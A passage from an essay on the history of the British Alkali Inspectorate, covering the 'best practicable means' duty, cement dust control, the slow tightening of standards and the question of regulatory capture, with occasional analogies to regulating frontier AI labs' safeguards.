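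Hawes accepts that chemical pollution in the town was much lower by the early 1890s than 25 years earlier, but he attributes an important part of the improvement to the decline of the Leblanc trade. The price of bleaching powder collapsed after 1889, and by the mid-1890s a third of the town's Leblanc works had stopped operating. He attributes the inspectors' weakness partly to the size of the waste heaps, which covered more than fifty hectares. Some heaps were decades old, and an inspector could rarely prove whose waste was draining into the brook. Smith was also asking for an expensive and uncertain remedy in hard times, and his superiors at the Board sometimes overruled him.

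St Helens was probably worse than most districts. Tyneside firms shipped their waste out to sea for about 4d a ton, while Lancashire firms paid a shilling or more to pile it on land. Hawes leaves open whether other districts had the same trouble.

### Dust after 1958

The usual evidence for the twentieth century is what ministers told Parliament. In December 1971 Eldon Griffiths, a junior environment minister, told the Commons that emissions had fallen between 1958 and 1970 even though industry had expanded (Hansard, 1971). He said cement works had cut their dust from over 100,000 tons a year to about 36,000, and power stations had cut grit and dust from over a million tons to about 200,000. Plants that sintered iron ore, baking fine ore into lumps for the blast furnace, had cut their solid emissions from 85,000 tons to under 40,000.

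These are falls of roughly 64%, 80% and more than half. Denis Howell, a later minister, said that cement output had grown by 60% while emissions fell by 64% (Hansard). On those numbers, dust per ton of cement fell by more than three-quarters, and without any improvement the works would have emitted about 160,000 tons.

The cement figures are not fully consistent. In May 1972 Griffiths said that emissions had fallen from well over 100,000 tons in 1962 to below 40,000 by 1971 (Hansard, 1972). If his starting figures for 1958 and 1962 are both right, the works made little progress between those years and nearly all of it in the next eight. Howell's 64% is also the same fall that Griffiths had already reported for 1970, so either cement dust stopped falling after 1970 or Howell was repeating an old number.

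Outsiders could not find out which. In the 1971 exchange another MP asked whether the Inspectorate would publish its data, and Griffiths refused because firms had supplied it in confidence. Williams found that the Inspectorate generally had to rely on industry to do its own monitoring, and sometimes asked for no more than one measurement a year. In 1973 the inspectors carried out just over 2,000 gas analyses and took nearly 2,000 samples, about one of each for every plant on the register. That was too few to produce national tonnages, so the totals were probably calculated from companies' returns. Such totals can be roughly right, but their second digit is unreliable.

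The minister had also chosen figures that covered only three industries, out of some sixty classes of registered works, and only their solid emissions. They left out sulphur dioxide and all other gases.

### How much of it was BPM

The well-known fall in pollution in 1864 and 1865 came from a fixed percentage requirement, a remedy that already existed, and inspectors who took measurements, not from the best practicable means (BPM) duty. Even after 1874, a fixed limit governed the acid in the chimney gas, so BPM mattered there mostly for how owners ran their plant.

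In 1888 the sulphuric acid works released an average of 0.737 grains of sulphur gases per cubic foot, less than a fifth of the four grains the law allowed. Inspectors using BPM may have pushed emissions that far below the limit, but the firms had reason to catch the gases anyway, because they could have made the escaping sulphur into acid and sold it.

Hydrogen sulphide at St Helens better shows what the duty did when technique was uncertain and the remedy cost money, and for most of two decades it did very little. Many of frontier labs' safeguards are also costly and uncertain in effect, so the St Helens case is probably a better guide for them than the acid gas. This is an inference, and the analogy is limited because the waste heaps had built up over time and had no clear owner, while a lab knows which models are its own.

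Dust provides the strongest evidence that BPM cut pollution. None of the fixed limits in the 1906 Act covered dust, so the BPM duty was the inspectors' main legal tool against it. The timing fits well for power stations, most of which came under the Inspectorate in 1958, the year the minister's comparison starts. Profit is also a weaker alternative explanation for dust than for acid, because captured acid could be sold to the bleaching trade and captured grit had no similar market.

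Other causes contributed too. The state owned the power stations, which must have made it easier to persuade them to spend. Growing industries build new plant, which is often cleaner whatever the inspector requires, though under BPM he had a say in its design before it opened. Private suits still had some influence. The sulphur-removing equipment that Manchester Corporation rejected in the Farnworth case went into Battersea power station in 1930, without the Inspectorate's involvement, after the corporation's chief engineer moved to London.

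The duty may have caused most of the fall in power-station grit and a good share of the fall in cement dust, though we can't put a percentage on either. The cement record also counts against it, because inspectors had been visiting those works since the 1880s and the works were still releasing over 100,000 tons of dust a year in 1958.

A firmer answer would need a comparison with similar plants under a different regime. Griffiths told the Commons that he doubted whether any other country had done as well, but he gave no foreign figures. In its 1976 report, the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution tried to compare the Inspectorate with the local councils that controlled all other premises. Williams reports that the Commission found this impossible, partly because the Inspectorate had the most difficult plants.

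## How did the standard tighten, and where did it stall?

Between 1864 and 1987, Parliament or a minister could tighten the standard by changing the law. From 1874, the inspectors could also tighten it by raising what they accepted as BPM. The table lists the main steps.

| Year | Change | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| 1863 | Alkali works must condense 95% of their acid gas | Parliament |
| 1874 | Adds a limit of one-fifth of a grain of acid per cubic foot, and the BPM duty for other gases | Parliament |
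| 1881 | Extends the duty to more trades and lets the minister add processes and gases by order | Parliament |
| 1884 | Order on salt works and cement works | Minister, with a confirming Bill |
| 1935 | Cement works come under BPM, with a dust limit of 0.5 grains per cubic foot for new kilns | Minister and inspectors |
| 1958 | Power stations, steel works and other heavy industries join the list | Minister |
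| After 1962 | Much stricter dust control at cement works | Inspectors |

Most of these steps extended the rules to new trades without tightening them for those already covered. Adding a trade was fairly quick after 1881, although the 1884 order still needed a short Bill to confirm it (Hansard). Ministers were still using the power in December 1971, when Eldon Griffiths told the Commons that the government had recently added several more processes (Hansard, 1971).

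Tightening was rarer. Parliament never changed the limit of one-fifth of a grain per cubic foot, which was still law, in metric units, when the repeal of the 1906 Act began in 1994. In 1888 the alkali trade's chimney gas already averaged 0.089 grains per cubic foot, less than half the limit, according to the article that HackerNoon reprints. The inspectors could not require that average, because the law stopped them from objecting to any concentration within the limit.

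### The elastic band

Smith and Fletcher offered their "elastic band" as the remedy for a standard that became outdated in this way. Pontin quotes the argument from the 1878 Royal Commission on Noxious Vapours that "best practicable means" (BPM) bound an owner more tightly than any definite figure could.

The alkali trade only half supports Fletcher's further point that fixed limits discourage improvement. In Smith's first year many works did far better than the 95% rule required, so the limit did not stop owners from going further. But a few only just met it, and the inspectors had no power to hold them to what the others were doing. A duty to use the best practicable means gives inspectors that power, provided they know what the leading works are doing.

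BPM also gave the inspector more to do. Smith told the Commission about a type of furnace that had accidents every week and almost every hour. He said the inspector had to bear the responsibility for the difficulty while the trade had nothing better. Once somebody built a reliable furnace, which he expected very soon, most of the responsibility would pass to the manufacturer. This gave an inspector who shared his view a good reason to help find the better furnace.

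The Treasury at first saw inspectors as policemen and paid them modestly, but Smith persuaded it that the job included research, and he won a large rise and, usually, funds for laboratories and equipment. When he started, few alkali makers had good laboratories and fewer still employed chemists. By 1876 he was reporting that people in the works watched the inspector's methods, copied or criticised them, and compared results with him. According to the Environmental Chemistry Group, the case for BPM where nobody yet had a remedy was that an owner who did his best and worked closely with the inspectors was more likely to develop one.

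Much of this evidence comes from Smith's own reports, and he had an interest in presenting his methods as successful. The arrangement also depended on his energy, because the statute did not require inspectors to look for better techniques. His successors were stretched more thinly. Pontin writes that by 1900 the Inspectorate covered roughly a thousand large works and ten times as many processes as in 1864.

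### Cement before 1935

Cement was a much harder case than alkali. Makers burned chalk and clay in kilns, and people nearby had complained about the fumes since the 1850s. Nuisance law gave them little help. A witness told the Royal Commission that cement workers mobbed people who threatened to sue and threw stones at their carriages. John Bazely White & Co., whose works had 25 chimneys, settled one dispute by buying the land it had polluted.

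Smith could inspect cement works but had no BPM to impose on them. He found the trade backward and its kilns medieval, with smoke from their short cones rolling along the ground. Makers were using salt water and salty clay, which gave off hydrochloric acid gas in the kiln, so he designed one cheap improvement, a process that used fresh water. Pontin thinks clean materials cost about the same as salty ones at the time, which left the makers with no reason to object.

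Dust was more difficult. In 1886 the physicist Oliver Lodge tried electrostatic precipitation at a lead works in Chester. A precipitator charges the dust in flue gas by passing the gas between high-voltage electrodes. The charged particles stick to one electrode, and a mechanism shakes them off into a hopper. Fletcher took an interest but did not pursue it, and the device became BPM for cement only in 1935.

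That figure overstates the inspectors' delay. The old kilns worked slowly, and their gases left at low speed. Dust became a serious nuisance with the rotary kilns of the 1900s, whose fast exhaust carried it over the neighbourhood, according to *Kiln Exhaust Gases*, a history of British cement plant. The American Frederick Cottrell patented his precipitator in 1907, at first for catching liquid droplets. A companion history, *Dust Emissions on the Thames*, records that a Californian works was the first to use one on a cement kiln, in 1911. So the inspectors were about 24 years behind a working example. Until 1935 they could only advise cement makers, and for a time the Chief Inspector expected longer kilns to solve the dust problem.

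The minister could require BPM at cement works only where the expense was reasonable. That was hard to judge while no British works had a precipitator, so it was hard to require the first one. The first was installed in 1928 at Wishaw in Scotland, after the local authority had obtained injunctions against the works. A Thames-side works followed in 1933. This history fits well with Pontin's general view that lawsuits produce the first working version of a clean technique and regulators then spread it.

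### Cement after 1935

From 1935 the inspectors expected every new cement kiln to have a precipitator and to keep its dust below 0.5 grains per cubic foot of gas (about 1,200 milligrams per cubic metre). They settled the details with the industry, which won a large exception for smaller works, where a good set of chains inside the kiln could count as BPM.

Makers hung chains in their kilns to pass heat from the gas to the wet raw material. The chains raised output by 20 to 50%, but in most cases they also raised the dust, because they broke up the material as it dried. The firms were therefore credited with pollution control for a device they bought to make more cement. The exception also assumed that the material would still be about 12% water when it left the chains. *Dust Emissions on the Thames*, whose writer worked in the industry, describes a Humber works in 1978 where nobody had ever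 measured the moisture and the material left the chains at 650°C. Firms kept opening new kilns without precipitators until 1962.

The inspectors had the most power when a works wanted to expand. They could refuse a new kiln until the owner fitted precipitators to the old ones. At Swanscombe in Kent in 1935, three kilns only six years old got precipitators along with the new one, and the inspectors made similar bargains elsewhere as late as 1967. A works that did not expand could put off fitting them, since the inspectors normally let existing plant run to the end of its economic life. The works at Lewes got its precipitator in 1980 and closed a year later.

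By the outbreak of war in 1939, the inspectors had got eighteen precipitators running on the Thames, at £30,000 to £40,000 each. In 1948 a minister told the Commons that steel rationing was delaying the rest. *Dust Emissions on the Thames* calls this excuse specious, because the firms were still reluctant in the 1950s, when steel was easy to get. The pace of installation supports that charge. The Thames works added eleven new precipitators between 1948 and 1962, compared with eighteen in about four years before the war, though they also overhauled or rebuilt eleven old ones.

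The existing precipitators were not reliable. In 1953 Harold Macmillan, then the minister responsible, had to explain that five in north-west Kent had failed, according to Hansard. In the twelve months to November 1962 the area had at least five heavy falls of dust. Local people said conditions were the worst in 25 years, and the minister received about 13,500 printed postcards of protest in just over three weeks (Hansard, 1962), though Pontin describes these as signatures on a petition.

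The works responsible had precipitators, but the clay had made them less effective. Two companies were running out of good clay and had turned to the Cliffe marshes, which the sea had flooded in the early 1950s. Salts from this clay evaporate in the kiln and then coat the dust in a layer that resists electric charge, so the precipitator catches less of it.

F. V. Corfield, a junior minister, said that nobody could be blamed for failing to foresee this (Hansard, 1962). Pontin sees the trouble as more political than technical, because low-salt clay had become scarce and expensive and much of Whitehall backed an industry that was rebuilding bombed towns. The details favour Pontin's view. By the time Corfield spoke, one works had already gone back to suitable clay and the companies had permission to bring more across the estuary from Essex, so better clay was available to firms that would pay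 for it.

Better equipment was available too. The makers of the new precipitators at the Bevan works claimed an efficiency of 99.9%. According to Hansard (1962), recent units let through dust equal to 0.2% of the cement made, while older ones had at times averaged 0.8%. The Thames works produced four million tons of cement a year, so those rates would mean 8,000 and 32,000 tons of dust. Both rates were improvements on 1948, when *Dust Emissions on the Thames* estimates that the works released about 4,500 tons a month, or roughly 1.3% of their capacity. But Corfield also told the House that the companies had met the Inspectorate's requirements, so the old precipitators had counted as good enough. Another minister, in Hansard (1962), blamed Britain's head start, which had left it with some out-of-date machinery.

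Corfield promised to work towards a firm programme to give every Thames-side kiln a precipitator of the highest efficiency. One working kiln still had none, because its owner had been expecting to close it. Early the next year, the ministry also agreed to publish average dust figures for the Thames works, though not figures for each works (Hansard, 1963). *Dust Emissions on the Thames* calls the rule change that followed radical. National totals for cement dust fell by more than half between 1962 and 1971, which is consistent with that. The inspectors could probably have asked for much of this earlier.

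### Every ten to fifteen years

Cement was an extreme case, but limits moved slowly elsewhere too. According to Williams, Social Audit found in 1974 that the Inspectorate had changed its presumptive limits only every 10 to 15 years. Social Audit concluded that such infrequent changes did not show a need for the flexibility the inspectors prized. Ministers could have revised legal limits by order at least as often.

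Parliament, though, did not change its own limit on acid gas for a century, so even a slow inspector updated limits more often than the legislature did. The greater weakness was that limits were revised infrequently and old plants stayed in use for a long time. If control equipment lasts twenty years, a plant that opened just before a revision could close still working to a limit set 30 to 35 years earlier.

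Ministers did little to speed up the tightening. When an MP asked whether the inspectors would allow less cement dust now that control had improved, Denis Howell replied, according to Hansard, that they were fully aware of technical advances. He then cited the reductions since 1958 but offered no new limit.

### Ogus and Pontin

The legal scholar Anthony Ogus argued in a 1982 book with Richardson and Burrows that standards of this kind stall by their nature. When a regulator prescribes a firm's equipment, the firm has no incentive to pollute less than the equipment allows or to research better equipment. Successful research may cost the firm money twice, by making its existing plant obsolete and by giving the inspector a stricter standard to impose.

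Pontin thinks Ogus gives up on regulation too quickly. He accepts that the statutes never obliged anyone to innovate, but says the inspectors interpreted BPM as giving them a wider role. They spread known techniques, looked for better ones, and then required them. Smith is his main evidence. Pontin says this role declined in the twentieth century, when industry was less prosperous or Whitehall put immediate growth first. He concedes that regulation never produced new techniques as much as lawsuits did.

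Ogus and Pontin disagree less than they seem to, because Ogus describes firms' incentives and Pontin describes the inspectors' behaviour. Smith's research does not refute Ogus. If firms have no reason to look for better techniques, somebody else has to, and for a while the inspectors did. When the inspectors stopped doing research themselves, the cement trade behaved much as Ogus would predict.

His argument leaves out the companies that sell control equipment. Lodge Cottrell, which made the Bevan precipitators, stood to gain whenever the inspectors asked for better controls. Another supplier, Evans Electroselenium, offered in 1962 to install flue-gas monitors at its own expense for a three-month trial. Pontin also cites a literature on firms that profit by anticipating a stricter standard. A firm will try this only if it believes the standard will rise soon, and firms had little reason to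 believe that when the standard changed once every 10 to 15 years and old plants were exempt.

### When the inspectors could tighten

Pontin ends with what he admits is a crude list of conditions under which regulation can drive cleaner technique. The firms should be financially comfortable and their leaders benevolent. The regulators should have a high scientific reputation and superiors who trust their judgement. A law cannot do much about benevolence, but the cases suggest some conditions that are easier to check.

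The standard could tighten only where somebody had already made a remedy work. Inspectors had Gossage's tower in 1864 and the precipitators at Wishaw in 1935. At St Helens, where nobody had a reliable way to treat the waste until the 1880s, the duty achieved little.

The remedy also had to be affordable. In 1962 a precipitator cost about £100,000, so the eleven that the Thames works had added since 1948 would have cost about £1.1 million at that price. Sydney Irving, the MP for Dartford, pointed out that Associated Portland Cement's earnings had risen by £2 million that year. The industry could evidently have bought more precipitators and installed them sooner.

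The inspectors' research mattered most where there was no proven remedy to copy. Smith's fresh-water process is the clearest example, and it cost the makers almost nothing. His standing also helped, since owners who had seen an inspector solve one problem in their works were probably more willing to believe him when he said another had a solution.

None of this was enough without outside pressure. After 1935 the cement inspectors had a proven device, a legal duty to enforce and an industry that could pay, yet old kilns ran without precipitators for decades. Progress came after the injunctions at Wishaw and the 13,500 postcards. Pressure was not enough without a remedy either, as the complaints at St Helens had shown.

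People in Kent could apply that pressure because the dust settled on their washing. The public cannot see a weak safeguard at a frontier lab, so a similar duty for AI would probably need another source of pressure, such as published test results.

Even in Kent, most of the pressure had to go through Parliament. A local council needed the minister's consent to bring a nuisance case against a registered works in the lower courts (Hansard, 1969), but not in the High Court. In November 1962, Irving warned that if the dust came back, the twelve councils in north-west Kent were very likely to ask for that consent and consider other legal action.

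## Was the Inspectorate captured by industry?

In 1962, twelve Kent councils considered going to court over cement dust, although enforcement was the Alkali Inspectorate's job. By then the inspectors had not prosecuted anyone, in any industry, for at least fifteen years. Critics saw this sort of record as a sign of regulatory capture. Ministers replied that persuasion had done more to clean the air than the courts could.

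### How to tell capture from cooperation

The political scientist Marver Bernstein, in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), described regulators as becoming captured as they age. A new agency has the support of an angry public, but the public loses interest while the firms do not, and the agency gradually adopts the firms' view of what is reasonable. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that regulation usually serves industry from the start. Industries obtain it for their own benefit, because governments can do things for them that the market will not, such as keeping out new competitors.

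Both accounts make capture easy to allege, since every regulator has some friendly dealings with firms. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone alleging capture has to say what the public interest required, show that the rules or their enforcement moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry intended this shift and took action that plausibly caused it. Carpenter and Moss call capture strong when the public would be better off with no regulation at all, and weak when industry influence makes regulation worse but still better than none.

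Strong capture does not fit the Alkali Inspectorate, given how far acid gas emissions fell in 1864 and 1865 and how far power-station grit emissions fell after 1958. Weak capture is harder to rule out, because it produces much of the same behaviour as cooperative enforcement, in which inspectors secure compliance through advice, negotiation and warnings, and prosecute only as a last resort.

For *Environment and enforcement*, the legal scholar Keith Hawkins spent 30 months in the field studying British water pollution officers. They bargained with polluters and reserved prosecution for the few whose conduct they judged deviant, although the law let them prosecute any violation. Hawkins replied to critics in *Compliance Strategy, Prosecution Policy, and Aunt Sally* (1990), arguing that companies commit vast numbers of violations, many of them minor, and that regulators with few staff have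 to choose among them. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* gives another reason that supporters offer for this approach: abstract rules fit complicated situations badly, so enforcing every rule in full is unlikely to achieve the rules' purpose. The approach assumes that most firms are willing to obey a law they regard as legitimate.

A low number of prosecutions is weak evidence of capture, because captured and cooperative inspectors both get on well with managers and rarely go to court. They should differ more clearly in other ways. A cooperative inspector relies on the threat of prosecution to get firms to follow his advice, so we would expect him to prosecute a large firm occasionally when it keeps refusing, and to welcome heavier penalties. He has to protect trade secrets, but he gains little by hiding a works' emissions from its neighbours. A captured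 inspector would be content with weak powers and would withhold any figures that might embarrass the firms or help someone sue them.

### Smith, Fletcher and the manufacturers

The early inspectors had friends in industry. Garwood (2004), in *Green Crusaders or Captives of Industry?*, studied how Smith and Fletcher enforced the Alkali Acts up to 1895. Smith spent summer holidays yachting with James Young, who pioneered paraffin production. Both inspectors sat on the council of the Chemical Society, which had many members from industry. Some manufacturers registered their works voluntarily because they wanted the inspectors' guidance.

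Smith also had ties to sanitary reformers. In 1844, twenty years before he became Inspector, he wrote to the *Manchester Guardian* in despair about the city's air, and the Royal Society elected him a fellow largely for his work on sanitary reform. The Manchester and Salford Sanitary Association, with which he was connected, began its own inquiry in 1875 into whether gases from chemical works injured people.

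The friendships matter more because several of the inspectors' decisions were lenient. Fletcher told the Royal Commission on Noxious Vapours that owners set up their works "not to condense gases, not to suppress vapours, but to make money", and he thought that any fancy process that interfered with this would only stop the works. In February 1880 Smith let the Seaham Chemical Company keep operating without enough equipment to condense its acid, on condition that westerly winds would blow the gas out to sea. The Local Government Board overruled him three days later.

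The case of Thomas Snape, a manufacturer who later became an MP, is more revealing. In September 1879 Smith asked the Board for permission to prosecute him. John Lambert, a senior Board official, urged the minister, George Sclater-Booth, to agree, reminding him "how often it has been alleged" that the Inspector failed to take proceedings. Sclater-Booth, who had publicly defended the shortage of prosecutions that year, gave permission. Snape then wrote to Smith, and the correspondence continued into November. According to Garwood, the affair ended in leniency, and Snape did not forget it. In 1893 he called at the Board to praise Fletcher.

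Snape's visit is consistent with either capture or cooperative enforcement, though it looks bad for the inspectors. Letting off an owner who promises to reform is ordinary cooperative enforcement, and the test is whether he then cleans up. The Royal Commission thought the inspectors' general policy of not prosecuting had been expedient at first but that they had kept it up too long.

But the number of court cases understates the pressure on Victorian owners, because until 1893 the chief inspector could also set fines for offenders he had decided not to take to court.

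Smith also challenged manufacturers in ways a captured inspector would have avoided. Hawes suspects that he brought his first two prosecutions, both against St Helens firms, to demonstrate his new authority. Some makers there claimed that chemical fumes protected people from infectious disease by disinfecting the air. One said that working amid chlorine made his men unusually healthy, and blamed their congested lungs on drink. In his 1874 report, Smith attacked the disinfection claim with statistics, some from St Helens. He also distrusted the makers' 1877 promise to keep acid out of the brook, and he turned out to be right.

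Both men wanted the law to cover more. Smith persuaded his civil service colleagues to extend the Acts to more gases, and Fletcher proposed in 1890 to make the treatment of alkali waste compulsory. Stigler's theory also fits this case poorly. The Leblanc makers helped to write the 1863 Act, but it did nothing to protect them from the Solvay firms that were ruining them by the 1880s.

The manufacturers intended to shape the rules and acted to do so, which meets part of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, but the inspectors' conduct does not meet the rest. They were lenient with struggling firms, especially when trade was bad, but they took powerful firms to court and asked for stronger powers. The St Helens council of the early 1870s fits the description "captured" much better, because the alkali makers ran it.

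The inspectors were worse at dealing with outsiders. In July 1880 the St Helens Health Committee asked Fletcher why he had done nothing about an escape of acid gas. He replied, in effect, that the committee would be better employed controlling other nuisances, which some councillors thought impertinent. Smith opposed stationing an inspector in the town because he thought the council wanted someone to lie in wait for offenders, whereas he saw the job as spreading good working methods. Yet the resident inspector was a success, and the council protested when the Board moved him away in 1887. The alkali maker David Gamble had himself asked for a resident inspector in 1878, perhaps because he found inspectors easy to deal with or because he wanted someone to watch his competitors.

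### Two prosecutions in nearly fifty years

Under Bernstein's theory, the danger of capture should come later, when the public has stopped paying attention. Twentieth-century prosecution figures closely fit this pattern.

Social Audit's 1974 report found only two prosecutions in nearly fifty years before the mid-1960s, according to Williams. Ministers told Parliament that the inspectors brought nine prosecutions in the 25 years to the end of 1971 (Hansard, 1972). A year-by-year table puts all nine in 1967 or later (Hansard, 1972), so there were none from 1947 to 1966. Hansard's *Alkali Pollution Prosecutions* (1974) gives figures for the next two years.

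| Years | Prosecutions |
|---|---|
| About 1917 to 1946 | 2 |
| 1947 to 1966 | 0 |
| 1967 to 1971 | 9 |
| 1972 | 3 |
| 1973 | 4 |

Eight of the nine prosecutions between 1967 and 1971 succeeded, with an average fine of £53. In June 1972 the Labour MP Michael Meacher told the Commons that the Inspectorate's bite was "derisory", and that industry derided it. Keith Speed, the junior minister, replied that its record was a success story, according to Hansard. The fines are poor evidence against the inspectors, because the courts set them under penalties Parliament had laid down. The government admitted in a 1970 White Paper that penalties for pollution were generally too lax. But a firm that could be fined £53 for running without a £100,000 precipitator had little to fear from a court, and the inspectors must have known it.

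The Factory Inspectorate, which enforced safety at work, prosecuted far more often than the Alkali Inspectorate. In 1973, by Williams's figures, it made 250,000 to 300,000 inspections and brought about 1,800 prosecutions, a number it called "still modest". That is roughly one prosecution for every 150 visits. The alkali inspectors made about 14,000 visits that year and brought four, or one for every 3,500. Some difference is reasonable, because a missing machine guard is obvious, whereas an alkali inspector had to name the missing remedy. But it is much harder to explain innocently why the alkali inspectors went twenty years without a single case, including the years when cement makers were building new kilns without precipitators.

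Industry had also shown that it preferred the Inspectorate to local authorities. At a 1957 public inquiry into the control of the most heavily polluting plants, the industrial lobby vigorously opposed giving local authorities more power, and an order the next year put those plants under the inspectors. Firms may have expected the inspectors to be more lenient, but they may also have had a legitimate wish to deal with specialists who understood their processes. The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution later agreed that only a national body could have the expertise to control the most technically difficult plants.

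Weak capture is most plausible for these years. The public interest is fairly clear in the case of cement, because a working device was available and the industry could afford it. Enforcement fell well short of that interest, and the wider industrial lobby had worked to keep the Inspectorate as its regulator. It is unclear whether industry's efforts caused the shortfall. Postwar governments badly wanted cement, so inspectors who gave way to the cement makers may have been following ministers' wishes.

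### Small offenders and frustrated councils

Prosecutions resumed in 1967, but the inspectors rarely prosecuted large firms. Most defendants were small operators, especially cable burners, who burn the insulation off scrap cable to recover the metal. Of the 17 prosecutions of registered works between 1968 and the middle of 1974, only two were in the North-West, the old centre of the chemical industry. According to Hansard (1974), there had been no recent prosecutions around Sheffield, a steel city.

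Capture would predict this pattern, but cooperation can explain part of it. Williams quotes the phrase "The contrite offender generally has nothing to fear." A cable burner in a scrapyard has no design for an inspector to approve and no long relationship to protect, so advice and prior approval are of little use against him. A large firm that wants to build a new plant has much more to lose by upsetting the inspectors.

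Williams gives five to nine prosecutions a year for 1970 to 1974, about half of them successful, with an average fine of around £50. Ministers reported only two prosecutions in 1970 and three in 1971. Williams may have counted separate charges, or cases that the ministers left out. Both sets of figures are very small for a register of about 2,000 works.

The inspectors look better if their prosecutions are compared with the 25 to 60 infraction letters they sent each year. On Williams's count they brought at least five prosecutions a year, which is at least 8% of recorded breaches even in a year with 60 letters. Local councils, which enforced the Clean Air Acts at other premises, reported 2,500 to 3,000 contraventions and 50 to 133 prosecutions a year, a rate of at most 5%. On the ministers' lower figures, the two rates may have been about the same. But the inspectors decided what to record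 as a breach, and 60 letters from 14,000 visits suggests that they recorded few.

The Clean Air Act of 1956 gave councils a limited power to prosecute registered works, but the Act of 1968 took it away. A council that wanted a prosecution under these laws then had to persuade the inspectors. Social Audit found that the inspectors had declined 18 of the 19 prosecutions that councils had urged.

The refusals may have been sound. A council could show that a neighbourhood smelled or that dust was settling on washing, but it usually could not name a practicable remedy that the works had failed to use, and without one the case would fail. However, nobody outside the Inspectorate could check whether the refusals were sound, because the inspectors also held the evidence. In most regulatory systems an outsider can either bring a case or see the file, but the neighbours of a registered works could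 only sue for nuisance, without the official measurements.

Another complaint concerned a state-owned polluter, the Central Electricity Generating Board. Lord Mowbray and Stourton said in the Lords that it was a fairly open secret that the inspectors had been "markedly reluctant" in dealing with it. Hansard's *Clean Air Act Enforcement of Provisions* (1974) shows that the government's spokesman did not deny this and said that a coming review would cover the point. Theories of capture focus on private firms, but a government department may find it even harder to take a nationalised industry to court.

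### Secrecy

Smith's annual reports listed works by registration number instead of by name, to protect commercially sensitive information. The Environmental Chemistry Group notes that they still gave a good deal of technical detail about each one, so a reader who knew a works' number could look up its record. A century later the public got less information. For the Thames cement works, for example, it got only average dust figures. In May 1972 a minister told the Commons that the inspectors' reports on a factory were closed to the public and to the trade unions there, according to Hansard. The annual reports did not name even convicted firms. When an MP asked in 1974 for the names of firms that broke the standards, Denis Howell said only that he would consider naming those that the inspectors had successfully prosecuted (Hansard, 1974).

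Frank Ireland, the Chief Inspector, wrote in his report for 1971 that communication with the public was extremely important, then explained that "only a relatively few people are capable of properly assessing emission data". A *New Scientist* editorial of November 1972, reproduced in the online archive Laetus in Praesens, quoted the remark and called this a "Nanny knows best" attitude. It also made the fair point that experts might disagree less if they could see the data.

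The inspectors had a partial excuse for their secrecy, because until 1974 section 2 of the Official Secrets Act and clauses in the pollution Acts mostly forbade officials to publish what they knew about a firm's discharges, even illegal ones. But Social Audit found that the Inspectorate refused to report in detail on individual plants even when no law prevented it. Ministers were no keener to publish. When the minister Eldon Griffiths refused in 1971 to have the Inspectorate's data published, he said it would be wrong "to coerce the Inspectorate", according to Hansard, although the inspectors were his own officials and he could instruct them.

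Firms did have trade secrets to protect. In a Lords debate on pollution law early in 1974, the Earl of Courtown described meeting a technical consultant whose firm was advising on a plant overseas. The consultant had learned how such plants worked while examining factory emissions for a British local authority. Courtown argued that competitors usually know the theory of a process, and that the valuable secrets are operating details such as temperatures, pressures and timings. Hansard's *Protection of the Environment Bill* also records Baroness White's complaint that local planning authorities got emission information only "by grace". Scientists had written to her that British tradition made the polluter the only person who knew enough to convict himself.

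Courtown's argument is a good reason for inspectors to keep quiet about how a plant runs, but not about how much dust leaves the chimney, from which a competitor could learn very little. The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution had reached a similar view of industrial waste in 1972. It thought confidentiality now served only to protect firms from lawsuits by people they had harmed. The small farmer in Derby's speech of 1862 could not prove whose gas had spoiled his land. By 1972 the measurements often existed, but the government would not show them to people like him.

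A frontier lab could make Courtown's argument about its safeguards, and would often be right, because the details might help a competitor or an attacker. By the same reasoning, the case for hiding how often a safeguard failed in testing would usually be much weaker, although some failure rates could also help an attacker. This is an inference from the pollution record.

The inspectors also publicly backed the managers of a works against complaints once they judged that it was using the best practicable means (BPM). They were no longer asking for stronger powers. In 1973 an MP's bill for tougher penalties and duties failed, and the Chief Inspector wrote that it had not been in keeping with the Inspectorate's traditions. He called the implications of the principle that polluters should pay "mind-boggling". His comment on the bill is one of the better pieces of evidence for capture, because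 Smith and Fletcher had wanted more law, and an inspector who relies on persuasion should normally want a bigger threat behind him.

### The verdict of 1976

By 1974 the critics included MPs whose constituents lived beside registered works. Betty Boothroyd, who represented West Bromwich, told the Commons that standards should reflect what people in industrial areas could be expected to tolerate, not what a manufacturer "can get away with". Howell answered that BPM had brought more technological progress against pollution than any other country had made (Hansard, 1974). The previous year Griffiths had defended the small number of prosecutions, saying that "a mainly punitive system would be neither desirable nor effective" (Hansard, 1973).

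Social Audit's report was harsher in tone than in its conclusions. Social Audit found that the Inspectorate had much to be proud of, but said that inspectors met complaints with "an aloof rebuttal" and that concern about the cost of their requirements to industry always threatened to override the public's safeguards. It called for the Inspectorate to become fully accountable. Anthony Crosland, the environment secretary, passed its points to the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution and asked for an answer within a year (Hansard, 1974).

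*Air pollution control* (1976), a report by the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution that Williams summarises, addressed claims that the Inspectorate's relations with industry were "cosy". The Commission had no doubt that the inspectors had generally bargained hard, and it was impressed by their power to approve plants in advance. But it criticised how they treated everyone else. They seemed "remote and autocratic", and irritated by people who questioned their decisions. It called their refusal to release emission figures "misguided". It also thought the government had underfunded the Inspectorate, leaving too few people to cover so many works.

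The Commission's view that the inspectors bargained hard deserves weight, because the Commission could question inspectors and firms directly. But it is difficult to judge how hard they bargained without the numbers, and the Commission itself recommended that the controlling authorities do more of their own testing. Its view was therefore an informed impression that no one had checked by measurement.

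The inspectors' record was improving by then. Prosecutions of registered works rose from one in 1968 to four in 1973, and the number of inspectors rose from 26 in 1970 to 37 in May 1974 (Hansard, 1974). In 1973 they also sat on 28 local liaison committees, some of which they had set up to involve local people. On Carpenter and Moss's test, the case for capture is weaker for the early 1970s than for the two decades after the war. The case is strongest on secrecy, which protected firms from lawsuits and inspectors from awkward questions. Firms had supplied their figures on the understanding that they would be kept secret, but the inspectors seem to have wanted secrecy just as much.

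The Inspectorate sometimes gave industry longer to meet a new standard than industry had asked for. Lobbying cannot explain these extensions, but a shared outlook can, so a test for capture that looks only for lobbying would miss them. The inspectors and the works managers had similar training, met regularly and thought of pollution as a technical problem, so each side probably found the other's idea of a reasonable deadline natural. Rules against lobbying would not have prevented this. A public representative in the talks might have asked why the deadline was so long, but the Inspectorate settled its standards with industry alone.

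## How did inspectors cope with knowing less than the firms?

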